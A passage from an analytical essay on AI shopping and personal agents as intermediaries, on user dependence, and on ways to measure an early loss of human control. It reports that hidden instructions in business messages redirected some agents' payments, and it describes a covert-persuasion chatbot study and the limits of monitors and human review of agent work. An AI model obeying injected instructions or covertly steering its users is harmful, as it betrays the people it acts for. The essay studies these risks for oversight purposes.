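| The reviewer gains by approving | Separate reviewing from producing, and stop rewarding sheer output |

Recording a view beforehand could have helped the data analysts who followed Claude Code's choice of method without noticing, because they would have known if they then changed their minds.

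Organisations can also test reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and seeing who catches them. This measures attention far better than an approval rate. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and an employer could use the results to judge staff. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so a company that adds these checks may lose customers to one that doesn't.

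They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only offers pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that its user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. This explains why adapting may be slow, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users have already changed how they supervise, by interrupting more and approving less.

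### When losing a skill does no harm

Even a permanent loss of skill may not matter. An accountant who has forgotten long division can replace a broken calculator with one of any brand and check one calculator against another. No manufacturer can charge her more for being bad at arithmetic, so practising long division would waste her time.

The same reasoning can apply where mistakes are serious. Suppose that AI did cut doctors' unaided detection rate from 28% to 22%. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If doctors using AI therefore detect adenomas in 36% of examinations, patients as a whole benefit as long as the AI is available for at least 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the unaided doctors in such trials had already lost some skill from using AI. If so, the 8 points should be added to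 22%, which gives an assisted rate of 30%, and the AI has to be available for more than 75% of examinations. A hospital whose system works on 99 days out of 100 would detect more adenomas overall in both cases, and could reasonably accept the loss of skill.

That calculation assumes that the AI fails at random and that everyone can see when it fails. But a system may work well on routine cases and fail on unusual ones, where an unpractised person is least able to help. Its failures may also be hard to notice, since a faulty summary can look just like a good one to anyone who lacks the knowledge to check it. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial lost the most in their ability to find errors, which they would need for such checking.

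A perfectly dependable tool can still leave its user in a weak position if she has no good alternative. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner would spend £200 worth of time a month handling supplier orders herself while she remembers how, and £600 worth once she has forgotten. If no other system is available, the intermediary can charge her up to £200 a month in the first case and up to £600 in the second. By Emerson's account, her skill, even unused, limits the intermediary's power over her. If she could easily switch to competing systems, they would protect her just as well, and she could forget how to order parts without losing anything.

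Competing systems protect a shop owner only if someone can tell which of them work. One accountant can safely forget arithmetic because plenty of other people could spot a bad calculator. If every shop stopped learning how to order parts, an owner whose system began ordering badly could switch to another, but no one could tell her whether it was any better.

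## AI agents as go-betweens in commerce, compared with platforms

In autumn 2026, Meta and OpenAI began offering consumers agents much like the one that orders parts for the bicycle shop. These agents stand between buyers and sellers, as Amazon does. The history of online platforms is a good guide to what the agents will do only if agents and platforms work in similar ways.

### What Muse and dots may do unasked

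Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. According to a company statement quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. It plans a task itself and carries out the plan once the user authorises it. A separate agent, Sentinel, helps stop Muse from doing things the user has not approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Later that month, CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported that the app had reached the top of Apple's App Store. By November it had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*).

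According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), a shopper can ask the agent Muse for a particular pair of shoes in time for a birthday, then close the app. Muse continues to compare sizes and delivery dates and prepares an order, but it needs her approval for each purchase, even if she has linked the shop and saved a card. She can let it read her email without letting it send any. She can check a log of its actions, take over its browser or stop the task. Unless she steps in, a standing request to look for a gift may run for days.

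On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced agents called dots, which schedule meetings, arrange travel, manage budgets and write software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always on, each with its own computer. The user sets goals and rules about what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts. OpenAI's earlier agent, as of July 2025, worked on one request from start to finish (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025), whereas a dot takes continuing responsibility for part of someone's life.

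Since 13 November, dots have also been able to pay for things, but only for US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one.

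Both agents are therefore at the stage where the bicycle shop's system fills the basket and waits for a yes or no. This approval gives the shopper more control over how much she spends than over what she buys. GeekRadar points out that the total can look right even when the shoes are the wrong size. She also hasn't seen most of the alternatives, so the agent has much of the real authority over the choice. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time.

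### How many shoppers want an agent to buy for them

AI still drives a small share of US online sales. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts the total at just under $50 billion in 2026, or roughly 3%, and forecasts nearly $300 billion, or 15%, by 2030. The 3% overstates how much shoppers have delegated to AI if it includes purchases by people who asked a chatbot for ideas and then chose for themselves.

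Few people seem ready to hand over the whole purchasing decision. *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027* (Silberstein, 2026) reports on a study by the research firm Forrester, which expects a group making up 5% of participants, mostly in their teens and twenties, to move towards conversational and autonomous agents. Forrester expects only a small portion of consumers to be comfortable giving an agent full purchasing power in the near future. In a *Vogue Business* survey described in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), 31% said they would let an agent shop for them if it understood their taste, and 72% would not share their card details.

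These answers may be a poor guide to what people will do in a few years. *Vogue Business* covers fashion, which many people enjoy shopping for, and the same people might be happy to let an agent buy printer ink. More than half of those surveyed had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty. Among Claude Code's users, experienced people turned on full auto-approval about twice as often as newcomers. Shoppers could also delegate more as they gain experience, particularly for cheap goods they can return.

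### Which companies let agents in

An agent is only useful where sellers admit it, and they disagree about how far to do so. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) and Constantin describe several policies:

| Company | What it allows outside agents to do |
|---|---|
| QVC | Complete purchases |
| Tapestry, which owns Coach | Sell its goods through Google's AI tools, but not use its own checkout |
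| Walmart | Let shoppers choose an item in Google's Gemini, after which Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket |
| Amazon | Nothing; it blocks them while building its own |
| United Airlines | Nothing in ticket booking, under a policy announced in November |

The banks JPMorgan and Schwab are blocking agents too. They reasonably worry about fraud, since an agent logging in to someone's account can look much like a thief.

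Customer data gives retailers another reason for caution. They welcome the visitors that AI assistants send, but want them to pay on the retailers' own sites, where the retailers can keep the data, according to TechRepublic's *AI Shopping Traffic Raises Retail Customer Data Concerns* (2026). Losing contact with customers is one of the risks that Cutolo and Kenney identified for businesses on platforms. Large retailers appear to be avoiding the loss of contact that many smaller sellers accepted with Amazon. A small shop has less choice, because it can't build an assistant like Sparky and may badly need the customers an agent could bring.

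Amazon is in the strongest position to refuse outside AI agents. About 61 million people in the US start their shopping research with AI, but according to PYMNTS, 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases took place on Amazon's own website. AI has so far changed where people research products more than where they buy them. An agent that can't buy from Amazon is much less useful to someone who does most of her shopping there, so she may prefer Amazon's own agent.

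### What search summaries did to publishers

Publishers encountered this kind of intermediary earlier, when Google began putting AI-written answers above its search results. The Pew Research Center examined the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the search pages that had a summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of the pages that had one.

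The summaries probably didn't cause the whole difference. Google shows them more often for questions with a short answer, and people might have clicked less on those pages anyway. But Newman (2026), in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*, cites data from the analytics firm Chartbeat showing that publishers' visits from Google search also fell by about a third worldwide in the year to November 2025. That comparison starts in the month of a US presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, so it too may exaggerate the summaries' effect.

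Google's summaries, unlike Facebook's Instant Articles, did not require publishers to agree to anything new. Readers delegated the reading of several pages to Google, and the publishers lost visits and advertising revenue. Each reader saves a minute and has no reason to think about how the articles are funded. If enough publishers closed, readers might regret it, as Ithaca's travellers regretted losing their railway, and the summaries would have fewer sources to draw on. A publisher could refuse to let Google summarise its text, but the available settings also removed the description from its ordinary search listing, so it would lose even more visitors.

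### What agents choose when they shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave several AI models shopping tasks in a mock online store. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, reviews and labels to see which affected the agent's choice.

The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but the strength of these preferences varied greatly between models. All the models favoured products in the top row, though they preferred different columns. They were less likely to buy a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy one the store had endorsed. When another AI system made small changes to a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, the product's market share sometimes rose substantially.

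These results suggest that sellers could come to depend on AI companies' internal decisions. If a popular agent moved to a new model that weighed ratings differently, some sellers would suddenly lose customers even though their products and shoppers' tastes had stayed the same. YouTube creators faced the same problem when the company's engineers changed what the recommendation system rewarded.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft, in which 100 customer agents looked for services such as meals and home repairs from 300 business agents. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search system found them the right businesses. They did much worse as the number of options grew.

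All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner needs a plumber. One replies in a second and quotes £200, and another takes ten seconds and quotes £150. If the agent accepts the first offer, the owner sees a plausible bill for £200 and has no reason to suspect that she could have paid £50 less. Instructions hidden in a business's messages also led some models to send their payments to the wrong place.

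The businesses in these experiments were invented, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2025. An agent's developer could also make it wait for several offers. These weaknesses may not last, but users will find it hard to notice whatever weaknesses replace them.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude buy and sell their real belongings in an office market. Anthropic also ran versions of the market that randomly assigned each person a stronger or weaker model. People with the stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one considered their deals about equally fair. Although this was a small, friendly group of colleagues trading cheap goods, the result suggests that relying on competition between agents is risky, because customers won't leave a poor agent if they can't tell it is poor.

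### Covert steering and open persuasion

Agents could also steer people on purpose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this for political opinions by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

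Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a political argument.

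Open persuasion can be powerful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with world-championship debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could win a £1,000 bonus. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI has had a comparable effect outside such studies, which is consistent with the small effect of covert persuasion.

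These findings are more reassuring about political chatbots than about shopping agents. The covert chatbot had to wait until someone mentioned the policy and then overcome an opinion that person already held. A shopper who asks for a pushchair raises the subject herself and may have no opinion about brands. The agent also doesn't need to change her mind, because it can choose a pushchair and put it in the basket. The data analysts who usually accepted Claude Code's choice of method were in a similar position.

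### Platforms and agents, point by point

The two kinds of intermediary differ in several ways that affect how much power they can gain:

| | Online platforms | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Buyers and sellers each go where the others already are | An agent can be useful to its very first user, because it shops on existing sites |
| Stored personal data | Purchases, viewing habits, reviews and followers | Messages, plans and tastes from many parts of a user's life |
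| Defaults | The order of search results and the main purchase button | The order the agent has prepared |
| Who pays | Mainly sellers and advertisers | Some users through subscriptions; OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now |
| Visibility of choices | A long list, including ads, that a shopper can scroll through | A proposed order and a record of what the agent did |
| Ease of switching | Easy for most shoppers, but hard for established sellers | Easy to install another agent, but harder to move its memory, permissions and standing tasks |
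| Breadth of tasks | Usually one kind of activity, such as shopping or watching videos | Shopping, email, travel, budgeting and work |

Network effects helped Amazon and YouTube grow so large that rivals struggled to attract users. An AI agent starts without that protection, but its company could gain some by working with other companies. Meta is working with retailers such as Currys and Marks & Spencer, and in some cases users can link their accounts so that Muse can look up a booking or reorder something. OpenAI is working with several fraud-detection firms, which may help shops recognise its agents as legitimate. Retailers have less reason to support an agent with only a thousand users, so a newcomer with a better model might still be unable to work with many shops.

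Who pays will probably matter more. Most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing when it introduced purchases in September 2025, and Fortune (2025) described shopping as a way to earn money from them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) put the number of users at 1.2 billion by November 2026. A period without commissions doesn't reveal much about later terms, since YouTube and Amazon also offered generous terms at first.

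Suppose an agent's company later earns commissions. The agent finds two equally good toasters, one for £36 with no commission and one for £40 with a commission of £4. If it chooses the more expensive one, the shopper pays £4 more than necessary, and £40 still looks like a normal price. Fifty similar purchases a year would cost her £200. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, she could notice the pattern and still do nothing, because checking each purchase would be more trouble than the £4 is worth. A subscription would reduce this conflict of interest, as long as the company didn't also take money from sellers.

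Agents may also know far more about their users than a shop does. Sataua describes how Muse can draw on years of activity on Meta's services and turn a recipe saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta promises not to share Muse's data with its advertising systems, and users can disconnect services or opt out of training on their interactions. The promise is valuable, but Meta could want to change it once many people rely on Muse. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* reports that Meta revised Muse's terms in talks with the UK's competition regulator before launching it there, so Meta can't set whatever terms it likes.

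Agents might create more dependence than platforms did because they could handle a wider range of tasks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, the head of OpenAI's products wants to build one personal agent that helps with everything in a user's life. Someone who leaves Amazon still has her calendar and email. If she leaves an agent that handles her shopping, travel, bills and messages, she has to rearrange all of them at once, including the connections between them. In the worked example, each connected task likewise added more to the difficulty of leaving than the one before.

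### The case that agents will weaken platforms

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make buying and selling much easier. Their title, *The Coasean Singularity?*, refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who drew attention to transaction costs, such as the effort of finding someone to trade with, agreeing on terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. Platforms became valuable partly by reducing those costs. If agents can reduce them further without a platform, buyers and sellers need platforms less.

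Suppose the bicycle shop's owner can buy a repair stand for £90 on a large platform or for £80 from its maker's website. Finding the website and checking that it's trustworthy would take an hour, which she values at £15. She therefore buys from the platform, which can keep part of the extra £10. If an agent does the search for £1, she saves £9 by buying from the maker. The platform must then charge less or offer something worth the difference. Agents could also make advertising on platforms less valuable, since agents in the mock store tended to avoid sponsored products.

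Sellers would gain too. A good product with no reviews and a poor ranking might find buyers if agents looked past the first page of search results. Agents could also make multihoming (using several platforms at once) easy, for example by listing a shopper's old bicycle on five sites.

Shahidi and colleagues don't expect AI agents simply to benefit consumers. When sending an enquiry takes no effort, sellers may receive thousands that don't lead to a sale, and they might respond by making their prices harder to compare. The overall effect is still unclear and depends largely on whether an agent can work across platforms or only inside one. Amazon has already moved to block outside agents from its store.

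The benefit also depends on sellers being free to charge less elsewhere. If the FTC is right that Amazon punishes sellers whose goods are cheaper on other sites, the maker of the repair stand may charge £90 everywhere, leaving even a perfect agent with no lower price to find.

### The case that platform-owned agents deepen dependence

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue, by contrast, that if the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce also control people's agents, those companies will watch users more closely and make it harder for them to leave. They have the same concern about companies trying to replace today's dominant firms.

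An agent owned by a shop can make this worse even if it is honest. Suppose Amazon's agent finds the best product on Amazon in seconds but doesn't look elsewhere. This step benefits the customer by saving her time. But searching the rest of the internet takes as long as before, so it seems more tiresome by comparison. She will probably do it less often and gradually lose track of what other shops charge.

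As an alternative, Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which users would control and which would act only for them. They think this would require capable models and computing power that platform companies don't own, common standards that let agents work with different services, and rules to stop platforms from shutting these agents out.

Their paper is an argument about where present incentives lead. It could not test whether users had become more dependent, because agents were too new in 2025. The argument also depends heavily on who owns the agent. An agent that belongs entirely to its user could still accept the first offer it receives, and could be easier to trick if nobody maintains it. An AI company that owns no shop has a good reason to search widely, at least until shops start paying it. The argument is strongest for companies such as Amazon and Walmart, which sell goods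 and also supply the agent that chooses among them.

AI companies can also decide who gets to offer their models. From 20 November 2026, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*). Apps that only use a model within their own features are exempt. There may be good security reasons for the rule. But services that offer many companies' models in one place make it easier to switch between them, and these services would need OpenAI's permission to include its models.

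### How much cheap and open models help

AI companies have a problem that Amazon never had, because their main product quickly becomes cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed one. A rival could therefore build a shopping agent on a nearly equal model without spending billions to train it, whereas Amazon's rivals can't copy its customer base this way.

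Cheap models make it much harder to charge a high price for intelligence alone. But in the worked example, the first intermediary could still charge the owner her full exit cost even when a rival was free. That cost comes from her records, permissions and habits, so cheap models don't remove it. An open model running on her own computer also starts with no information about her, and a shop's fraud system may have no record of it.

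Few shoppers will want to run an agent themselves, but a bank, a consumer group or a small company could run an open model for them. If several did, shoppers could choose an agent according to who paid for it and whose interests it served. They would still need a way to tell which agents got them good results, and *Project Deal* suggests that their own satisfaction isn't enough.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

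The comparison with platforms is strongest for sellers. A shop that gets most of its orders through one company's agent would depend on that company much as a creator who gets most viewers through YouTube's recommendations depends on YouTube. The company could change how the agent chooses, charge for access or come between the shop and its customers. Publishers have already lost readers in a similar way. But AI's share of online sales is only about 3%, so most retailers can still refuse an agent's terms without much loss, as several have done.

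For shoppers, AI agents most resemble platforms in the power of their defaults. People seldom look far beyond what an intermediary shows them, and an agent that presents one prepared order could influence them more than a page of search results does. It could do so without persuading them of anything, so the small effect of covert political arguments is not a strong reason to dismiss this influence.

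The comparison is weakest on competition. Network effects protected platforms, while agents can use shops that already exist, and rivals can build competing agents from cheap models. On that evidence alone, a repeat of Amazon's dominance looks less likely. That could change if shops admitted only a few large agents, which would give those agents the protection they now lack. It could also change if one agent took on so many connected tasks that switching to a better and cheaper rival would not be worth the trouble.

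It is too early to say whether agents will charge more once people depend on them, as platforms did. Muse and dots have been available for only a few months, and Amazon still took a fairly small share of sellers' revenue years after they began to rely on it. Agents' current terms are therefore weak evidence of what shoppers or shops would face after relying on one for several years.

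## Ways to measure a transfer of control early

An agent's present terms are a poor guide to its later ones, so users need something else to watch. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the causes of lost control, because people who rely on them can't correct problems in time. The take rate is a lagging indicator. Earlier measures might count the outcomes a person could still bring about, record how closely people supervise the system, or estimate how hard it would be to manage without it.

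### Counting what a person could still do

Research on robots and animals supplies a measure called empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information that a creature or machine could send from its actions, through its surroundings, to its own senses. Engineers call the most information a line can carry its channel capacity, and the definition treats the world as such a line:

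empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the action and *S* is what the actor later senses. The mutual information, *I*(*A*; *S*), is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions. If each action leads with certainty to its own visible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results.

If the owner of the bicycle shop can order brake pads from any of eight suppliers, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If her AI system shows her only two suppliers and she can't reach the others, she has 1 bit. If she can freely call up the full list, she still has 3 bits, even if she never looks at it, because Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ignore how the actor behaves in practice. But she must be able to see the result. If the system told her only that parts were on the way, and she could never find out who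 had sent them, she would have 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability *C* that she would reach it if she tried, given a model of how people actually behave and a discount for delay. Her power in bits is

log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that two certain outcomes count for more than two coin tosses, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, so the two measures agree in simple cases. They differ if the owner forgets, half the time, that the full list exists:

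| What the owner can do | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Order from any of eight suppliers | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Order only from the two she is shown | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| See two, and call up all eight at no cost | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| See two, and remember the full list half the times she needs it | 3 bits | 1.8 bits |

In the last row, two suppliers count fully and the other six count for 0.5² each. The total is 3.5, and log₂ 3.5 is about 1.8.

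A shorter list can also increase her power. People make more mistakes with long lists, and Heitzig and Potham show that someone who does so has the most power with a list of moderate length. Suppose the owner gets the supplier she wanted 88% of the time from a list of two, 60% from a list of six and 28% from a list of twenty. Her power is then 0.6, 1.1 and 0.6 bits, so an agent that cuts twenty suppliers to six may be helping her.

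Both measures count options without considering how good they are. Eight suppliers who all sell the same faulty brake pads give the owner 3 bits, while two excellent suppliers give her only 1 bit, though she would surely prefer the two. Empowerment even counts options that nobody wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface has seven switches, and at each step she can flip one or none. That allows 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but the switches don't affect any of her goals. Another interface lets her reach any one goal at any one step, or none at all, which allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant built to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches. Heitzig and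 Potham's measure avoids that mistake if somebody has drawn up a sensible list of goals.

### Estimating options from records

Calculating either measure requires knowing which actions are possible and how likely each is to lead to each result. The owner could write this down for brake pads, but nobody could do it for her whole life, and Heitzig and Potham work with small idealised games. For writing and programming, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes a shortcut by using an AI model to judge how predictable the next stretch of text is. The assistant fills in only the predictable part and leaves the real choices to the person.

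AI companies hold better data, because their logs record what people asked for and what they got. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive an estimate that uses only how often people get what they were after and how often they would have got it by chance. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want each of the eight suppliers. If the order goes to the one she wanted 90% of the time, the results carry at least 2.25 bits of information about her wishes. At 50%, the minimum is 0.6 bits, and at one in eight it is zero, since a random choice would do as well. A company could track this figure monthly, and it could fall long before anyone raised a price.

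The estimate depends on an accurate record of what she wanted. If the system influences her before she states a preference, as Claude Code influenced the data analysts, she will get what she asks for every time and the figure will stay high. One response is to judge results by the aims she started with. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index that subtracts what a person achieves with an adviser from what she could originally have achieved without one, both valued by her initial aims. A positive score means the adviser has left her worse off. This resembles the fairest version of the refusal condition, which imagines the delegator as she was at the start. But nobody can observe what she would have achieved alone, and the index could show that the adviser has left her much better off even if she is unable to leave.

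Measuring one person's control also misses the effects on everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an AI system can increase its user's options while reducing a bystander's. For example, the shop owner's score would not reflect any effect on the part-time assistant who used to answer the shop's emails.

### Scales of autonomy

A simpler approach is to grade how much the human still does, using the five roles that Feng and colleagues describe, from operator to observer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applied this scale to 30 agents. Agents that operate a web browser ranked at the top two levels of autonomy, and users could not easily steer five of the 30 agents while they carried out a request. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit, so their users had little information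 for measuring a transfer of control.

Other scales rate the AI system itself, and their scores can reflect ability rather than independence. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A more capable model will score higher on these benchmarks even if it consults its user as often as before.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers that also specify who takes over when the agent can't continue. At the middle tier, a loan agent gathers a customer's records but pauses for approval before each change to the bank's systems. One tier up, an agent closes minor trading alerts alone and hands the difficult ones to a person. Hsu and colleagues say the risk at that tier lies in the handoff, which works only if the person can still do the job. At the top tier, nobody approves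 actions as they happen, and if the agent can't continue, the system has to bring itself to a tested safe state. This scale comes closest to measuring control because it includes the ability to take the task back.

AI companies grade their own research in a similar way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the general direction and make decisions such as whether to release a model. Each company holds its own data, chooses what to publish, and uses its own definitions.

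A grade can provide an early signal because it changes the same day the setting does, but it doesn't reflect anything that happens within a level. For example, an owner who studies every proposed order gets the same grade, approver, as one who approves them all without looking.

### Whether supervision is real

Logs of approvals, refusals and interruptions can help tell those two owners apart. The AI company holds them, and a business customer may have a copy. They reflect changes quickly but are easy to misread. Claude Code's users approved 97% of single actions and rejected 39% of plans, so the rate depends heavily on what the agent asks about. A falling refusal rate may just mean that the agent has improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Developers who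 follow this advice will see approvals decline for a good reason.

The share of work that people review depends on how much work the agents do, as well as on how much people read. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that staff read about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. If the agents did twice as much work and staff read the same amount, the share would halve. The share does show how heavily the company relies on its monitors, but somebody has to test the monitors to learn whether that reliance is safe.

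Asking people how carefully they check is no substitute for testing whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes made an error that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent errors while feeling highly confident, and some ran checks that could never have revealed the problem. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart activity and mouse use. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, they found that no single habit separated good oversight from bad. For example, a short instruction can come from a careless user or a very clear one.

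Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that measured only satisfaction or speed would have considered the interface a success.

Even a careful reviewer has no control if a refusal changes nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click that has no effect on the action that follows. It recommends tracing a proposed action from start to finish to check whether the reviewer gets the evidence she needs, whether a refusal blocks every route, and whether a changed action needs fresh approval. Its author's own approval queue failed this audit. The test needs few resources, and any organisation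 could run it before measuring anything else, as long as it uses a copy of the system in which a failure does no damage.

Planted errors then test the reviewer. The shop's owner could ask a friend to slip a few orders for the wrong size of brake pad into the queue, blocked from going out, and count how many she catches. Unlike an approval rate, the catch rate doesn't depend on how good the agent is. It can also fall early, because attention may lapse well before skill fades. The test is also more realistic than most research on oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. The main danger is that reviewers learn to spot the planted errors because they are too obvious or too similar.

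This test can't detect deference when there is no error to catch. The analysts who followed Claude Code were choosing between two defensible methods, so they would have passed. People can measure this deference by recording their own choice first, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. Suppose the owner does this for 40 orders, disagrees with the agent on 20, and follows it on 18 of those. She would then know that the agent has most of the real authority over suppliers, which may be fine if its choices turn out better.

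For people who use AI for personal advice, the company could look for growing reliance. Sharma and colleagues tracked reliance, attachment and treating Claude as an authority in conversations that users had rated. All three rose modestly over the year to late 2025, although a change in who rates conversations could produce the same trend. These measures might give an earlier sign of a transfer of control than regretted messages do.

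### What it would take to do without the system

Measuring dependence requires facts about the delegator's own business. She already has most of them, but she seldom has a reason to compile them until she wants to leave the intermediary.

The shop's owner could estimate her exit cost by asking a rival provider what it would charge to move her records and reconnect her software, then adding the sales she would lose during the move. She could also estimate the cost of going back to doing the work by hand. The cheaper of the two is her exit cost. Dividing it by what the system saves her each month makes it easier to compare over time. If leaving would cost £3,000 and the system saves £500 a month, her exit cost is six months of savings. If the shop doubles in size and both figures double, the ratio is still six months, and she is no more dependent than before.

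In the earlier worked example, an owner who calculated the cost of leaving after every step would have seen that the third step raised that cost by more than she gained. She could have stopped there, slightly ahead, before the intermediary raised its charge.

An untested estimate can be much too low or much too high. A rival may quote too low a price in order to win her business, and she may not know which of her records she can't export. If migration tools have improved, last year's figure could be far too high.

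A second measure is the share of delegated tasks with a working alternative, meaning that another system or a person has recently done the real task. If the owner has delegated five tasks and, for three of them, has sent a real order, email or invoice by another route this quarter, her share is 60%.

The most direct test is to switch the system off for a while and time the work. If ordering took a shop three hours without AI in January and takes five in July, going back has become harder. The colonoscopy studies suggest that one bad day may be due to lapsed attention. If performance recovers by the third or fourth day, the skill is probably still there. New employees need a separate test because they may never have learned the job. An average over all staff would hide their results.

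Such trials take time, and a hospital has to plan them carefully. Heitzig and Potham suggest building the same idea into an AI system's design. The system would plan on the assumption that it might stop working at any step, which should make it less likely to leave people unable to manage without it. They have not tested this.

The take rate is the easiest measure to calculate because it requires only fees and sales figures, which both the intermediary and the delegator have. But it changes late in a transfer of control.

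### Statistical signs of a tipping point

Some systems change little for years and then change suddenly. A clear lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for a long time before it turns murky, and removing a little of the fertiliser won't make it clear again. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described statistical signs that may appear before such a change. As a system approaches its tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely and the measurements fluctuate more widely.

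A simple model shows why. Let *x* be this week's distance from normal. Next week's distance is *ax* plus a new random disturbance, where *a* is the fraction of the old distance that remains. The correlation between one week and the next is *a*, and the variance, which measures the size of the swings, is

σ² / (1 − *a*²)

where σ² is the variance of the disturbances. If *a* is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone in a week and the variance is 1.3σ². If *a* rises to 0.9, the same recovery takes between six and seven weeks and the variance is 5.3σ², four times as large, although the disturbances themselves are no bigger.

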